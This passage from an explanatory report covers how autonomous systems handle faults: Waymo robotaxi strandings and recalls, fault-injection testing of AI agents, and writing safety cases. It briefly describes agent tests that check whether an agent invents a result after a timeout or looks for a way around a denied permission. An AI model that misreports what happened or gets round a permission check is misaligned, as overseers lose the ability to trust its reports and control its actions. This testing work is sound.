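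All of these remedies depend on a network connection, which the event that creates the requests may also cut. The blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributes its delays to the volume of requests, but Smith points out that without wireless service its cars could not have received any help. Each car therefore needs to be able to get out of traffic by itself. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't qualify as a vehicle that needs no human fallback. This standard is demanding, since a car may have nowhere to pull over, but it correctly treats the wait for help as part of the car's behaviour.

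San Francisco asked the regulator to require each company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet and to update the plan as the fleet grows. In the invented example, the staff could only just keep up with four requests an hour from each of 300 cars, so a plan that worked at that size could fail completely at 800.

### The strandings of July and November 2026

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to watch San Francisco's fireworks, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the crowds and traffic around the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that many people in the area lost phone service. Koopman told the station that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants are not enough when 100 cars get stuck at once.

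Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and Gazetteer SF quotes the company as saying that unplanned road closures contributed. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that some cars sat in traffic until their batteries died, and had to be towed. Standing still is a safe state for an electric car only for a limited time, because its running computers drain the battery, and a car with a dead battery is much harder to move than one that is waiting for advice.

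The last resort, manual overrides for public safety staff, may have failed too. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the overrides "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). He asked for statewide standards, including proof that a company's system can handle a large incident. On 28 July, Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress, proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders and backing up intersections (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

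Waymo acted earlier when a storm flooded parts of the city on 18 November 2026. The company said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before stopping them (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). Waymo announced the pause in its app shortly after 11 am.

That was still too late for some streets. At about 10:20 am, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). A passenger elsewhere in the city wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support, he guessed because too many people were calling at once. Stopping at the edge of a flood is at least safer than driving in, which Waymo cars in San Antonio had done earlier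 in the year because of a software fault (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

Five days later, Waymo paused its service at 4 am, before the next storm and exceptionally high tides (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) gives the company's reasons). This was the clearest improvement since the blackout, because cars that are already parked don't need help. Pausing in advance works for events that people can forecast, but not for a substation fire or an earthquake. It also takes away a service that some people depend on to get to work at a hospital or home from a night shift, as Smith pointed out after the July gridlock.

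It is harder to judge whether the cars themselves cope better. Reports describe fewer stuck cars in November than in December, but there were fewer cars on the road, and news reports and videos don't give a reliable count. The number and length of stops per car-hour in each event would allow a fair comparison. Waymo's cars were still stopping in lanes that other drivers needed, and a passenger still couldn't reach anyone, so the fixes for dark signals had not solved the more general problem.

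### Whether copies of one AI model fail together

The cars in the blackout all ran the same company's software, so a rule that made one wait at a dark junction could make hundreds wait. A company that runs 1,000 copies of one AI agent has reason to expect something similar. The copies may give different answers, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, but they have the same training and often the same instructions and tools. A misleading document or a changed file format that confuses one copy is therefore likely to confuse others.

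As with redundant sensors, checking one copy with another helps only if the two tend to fail on different tasks. A designer can measure this by giving several copies the same faulty inputs and counting how often they fail together. The blackout doesn't show how often copies of a language model would do so. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is an indirect warning, because its human testers and automated check tended to miss the same commands even though they have far less in common than two copies of a model.

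Using a different model as the checker should help, though less if both models were trained on similar data. Companies can also install an update on a few copies first, so that a new fault affects only those. Neither step protects against the loss of a service that all the agents use. If 1,000 agents lose access to the same database and each one calls an engineer, the engineers will face a queue like Waymo's. Software should combine those calls into a single alert, because one repair will resolve them all, and the agents should pause in a state they can hold until the repair is finished.

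## Testing whether faults are really handled

OpenAI's automatic stop failed when it was needed, and by some reports so did Waymo's manual overrides. Fault injection can find such weaknesses earlier. Testers deliberately introduce a fault and check whether the system and its supervisors detect and handle it.

### Running a fault-injection campaign

Testers start with the list of faults and responders and choose the faults that could do the most harm, leave the least time to respond, or have no second responder. They also need to include silent faults, because a visible fault tests only the response to an error message. Accident and defect reports from similar systems can suggest other faults to test, such as a loose antenna cable or a sensor flag that stays on too long.

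*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) followed most of the remaining steps. It tested six language models as AI agents on 24 tasks in simulated services, such as travel booking and share trading. Software between the agent and its tools introduced one of four faults. Three were visible: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth was silent because the tool returned a value of the right type but with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent.

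Testers have to control when each fault fires, because the same fault can be harmless at one moment and dangerous at another. Each of Kraishan's faults fired once, at the first suitable tool call after a set step. Faults aimed at a particular tool could fire only when the agent used it, so they typically fired at step 5, compared with step 2 for the others. Differences between the faults may therefore partly reflect their timing. Timing also matters on the road. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. A test in which the officer stayed in full view would probably have missed the problem.

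Testers must also confirm that the fault occurred. Two of Kraishan's planned faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of trials, because the agent never called the affected tool in the rest. Kraishan excluded the 226 of 1,920 trials in which a planned fault did not occur. Counting them as passes would have made the agents look better than they were.

A fault-free baseline shows how often the system reports a problem when nothing is wrong. The agents reported one in 58.8% of trials with a silent fault, but also in 26.8% of trials with no fault. If these unrelated reports were equally common in both kinds of trial, the share of silent faults that the agents really noticed was:

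(58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%

Testers need to run each task several times because a language model's results can vary between runs. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. Someone who ran each task once with a fault and once without would therefore see different end states in more than a third of cases, even if the fault had no effect.

Detection, response and final state need separate scores because a failure in each calls for a different repair. An agent that never notices a wrong value needs a better check, while one that notices a broken tool but keeps calling it needs another way to do the task. A correct final state can hide a missed fault if the later steps happened not to use the wrong value. Whoever scores detection should not know which runs contained a fault. Kraishan used a language model as a judge, blinded in this way, and it agreed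 with a person in 85.9% of the trials that both scored.

The standard for passing has to suit the fault. In *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), an agent passes a timeout test if it acknowledges the timeout instead of inventing a result. If a tool denies permission, the agent must report the denial and not look for a way around it.

After a repair, testers should inject the same fault again. AgentCheck records every tool response in a normal run, then repeats the run with one response altered. After the developer makes a repair, AgentCheck repeats the altered run and confirms the repair only if every check that had failed now passes. On the weakest of five agents, retrying failed calls fixed timeouts but barely helped with out-of-date data.

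Passing the same test again is a minimum, because a repair may work only for that case. Testers should also hold back some variants of the test that the developers have not seen. They also need to test combinations of faults, which Mazumder and Lia did not do. For example, a car that can handle the loss of either traffic lights or phone networks may fail when a blackout disables both.

### Testing people and the handover

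Testing each part separately can make fault handling look more reliable than it is. If each of the five steps from detecting a fault to reaching a safe state works 95% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the whole response works only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At least some tests should therefore start with a fault and continue until the system reaches a safe state.

Testers should test the people who will do the job, with their usual workload and at different points in a shift. These people should not know when a fault is coming, and testers can arrange this by planting failures during ordinary work. The simulation needs to include everything the fault would cause, unlike Boeing's tests of MCAS, which left out the misleading alarms. In some trials, the supervisor should not answer or the connection should fail, so that testers can check that the next responder takes over.

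Remote staff need testing too. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped behind a school bus, got help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped. The operator may have misread the scene, or the camera view may not have shown the stop arms clearly. Testers could distinguish these explanations by showing operators recorded scenes and comparing their answers with what the images show.

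### ReliabilityBench and chaos engineering

ReliabilityBench tests AI agents in four simulated domains. As Kraishan describes it, the benchmark injects timeouts, limits on how often an agent may call a tool, incomplete responses and changes in data format, then checks whether the task still ends in the right state. This shows whether an agent remains useful when its tools fail, but an agent can pass without noticing the fault. Because the tools are simulated, the benchmark also can't reveal a mistake in a company's own installation, such as an alarm that nobody connected.

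ReliabilityBench adapts chaos engineering, in which engineers cause controlled failures in a live service to find weaknesses before customers do. Netflix popularized the practice with a program that randomly shuts down the company's servers. In a typical experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as completed orders per minute, and predict that it will stay steady. They then cause a failure that affects a small share of customers and stop the experiment if the measure falls too far.

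Chaos engineering tests whether the real service recovers, including the parts that nobody thought to simulate. It does not necessarily test whether anyone noticed the failure. If a spare server takes over without an alarm, customers can still place orders, but the company no longer has a spare and doesn't know it. Engineers should therefore check both that orders still go through and that the alarm goes off.

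Live experiments suit services in which a customer can repeat a failed request. They are a poor choice for a car in traffic or an agent that makes payments, which need to be tested in simulators, on closed tracks or on copies of the data.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system handles every fault in n independent tests. If it really misses a share p of such faults, the chance of this clean record is:

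(1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out a miss rate with 95% confidence, testers need this chance to be 5% or less. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the limit is:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system misses no faults in 300 tests, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%, because a system that missed 1% of faults would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300. For a limit of 0.1%, the same confidence requires 3,000 tests without a miss.

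One miss in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%. After repairing that fault, testers can't assume the other 299 results still hold, because the repaired software is a different system.

Repeated tests may also not be independent. If testers run ten scenarios 30 times each, and the system responds to a given scenario the same way every time, they have ten independent results instead of 300. The limit is then about 26%. Kraishan accounted for this by grouping trials of the same task in the statistical analysis.

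The limit applies only to the faults tested. Passing 300 tests with a dirty lens doesn't show that a system can handle a camera that keeps sending an old image. The mix of tests also matters, because 300 easy cases can't support a limit for a road where most cases are hard.

The same rule works for distance. With no event in n miles, the rate is below about 3/n per mile. It would take 300 million miles without a collision like Cruise's to show that such collisions happen less than once in 100 million miles, the lowest rate in the company's own estimate. Injecting the fault in a simulator is much quicker, but the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

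### Waymo's repairs for closed freeway lanes

Waymo had to show that a repair worked after its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. In April 2026 it reviewed six cases in Phoenix where its cars had passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars in May entered the lanes because their software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

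Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a construction zone. It updated the vehicles between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

From 1 October to 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times. On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Within days, three more cars entered lanes marked as closed with cones, on 9 November according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

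California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. It also cited a car that appeared to try to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city, and on 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, though it was still working on the remedy.

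Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the three entries California cited happened on 5 November, the day before the update. These may be separate from the three on 9 November, or one of the dates may be wrong, so it is unclear whether the November update failed. The June repair did not remove the hazard, because all the autumn entries came after it. It may have corrected the causes that Waymo found in May and left others in place.

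Even a week without an entry would not have shown that the November update worked. Eight entries in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days, and at that rate a week without one would happen by chance about 22% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an entry, with the same amount of freeway driving. To show a tenfold fall, it would have needed about 140. These periods would be longer if entries come in groups, as they did in May.

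Road workers should not bear the risk of such a trial. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. California wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. Specialists who intervene early may prevent the entries that Waymo needs to count, so its engineers should also work out what the car would have done if no one had intervened.

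### The school-bus repair and Waymo's overall record

A software update can also introduce a fault. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that used a new method to predict what other road users would do. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus treated themselves as blocking it and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

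Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It reported 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The older feature caused this behaviour only when the new predictions triggered it, so testing only the changed part would not have been enough. Every new release needs the full set of tests, including those for faults that engineers fixed long ago.

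Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after an update meant to fix the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the update was adequate. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished the update, according to International Business Times.

That doesn't prove that the repair had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the repair and the investigation. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. The Austin case suggests that some of the later violations may also have had other causes. But the repair did not end the violations, and a company that tested only for the original cause could have thought it had.

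Waymo attributes the freeway entries to unusual circumstances and says they caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal. In a statement that Wilkins quotes, the company called the November recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety.

By June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 82% fewer involving any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

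These figures apply only to city streets, because the human benchmark excludes freeways. They also end before the autumn entries. They count only crashes, so they omit a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have an unfixed fault.

### Writing a safety case

A safety case is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. Waymo says it uses one to judge whether its cars are ready. In a safety case, designers have to state who they assume will respond to each fault. They should also list operating signals, which are events or measurements that would show that an assumption has failed. The table gives an invented example for closed freeway lanes.

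| Part of the safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it meets |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent tests without an entry, using the current software and varied cones, signs and lighting |
| Assumption about detection | The car can recognise a closure that is not on its map |
| Assumption about who responds | If the car is unsure, a remote person answers within 20 seconds |
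| Operating signals | Any entry into a closed lane, or any answer that takes longer than 20 seconds |
| Action after a signal | Freeway trips stop that day until engineers have found the cause |

Writing down the assumptions makes them easier to question. A car at 65 mph travels about 580 metres while it waits 20 seconds for an answer, so a reviewer would ask what it does during that time.

The rule in the last row would have stopped freeway trips after the first entry in October. Waymo stopped them everywhere only after California's order, by which time there had been at least 11 entries. A limit of one event would be too strict for a minor fault, but the company should set the limit in advance, as with suspending service in a blackout.

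The company that wants to operate the system usually also writes its safety case, so it may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. A reviewer should look for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. For example, Waymo's crash record could be accurate without showing that its cars avoid closed freeway lanes.

### Questions for a reviewer

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
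|---|---|
| Who responds to each major fault, and is there enough time? | A responder table with time budgets, and the full spread of measured response times |
| Can the system detect silent faults? | Results for each silent fault, with the number of times it fired and the false-alarm rate in fault-free runs |
| Do supervisors notice failures during ordinary work? | The share of planted failures they caught, by workload and time into the shift |
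| Does the fallback work when the main system fails? | Tests that disable shared sensors, power, software and network connections, and continue until the system reaches a safe state |
| What happens if every unit needs help at once? | A test at full fleet size with the usual number of staff, showing how long the longest waits were |
| How much does a clean record prove? | The number of independent scenarios, the software version and the faults that testers left out |
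| Did the last repair work? | A repeat of the original fault, tests with new variants, and the rate of events before and after the repair |
| What would make the company stop? | Written limits, and records of what it did when events exceeded them |
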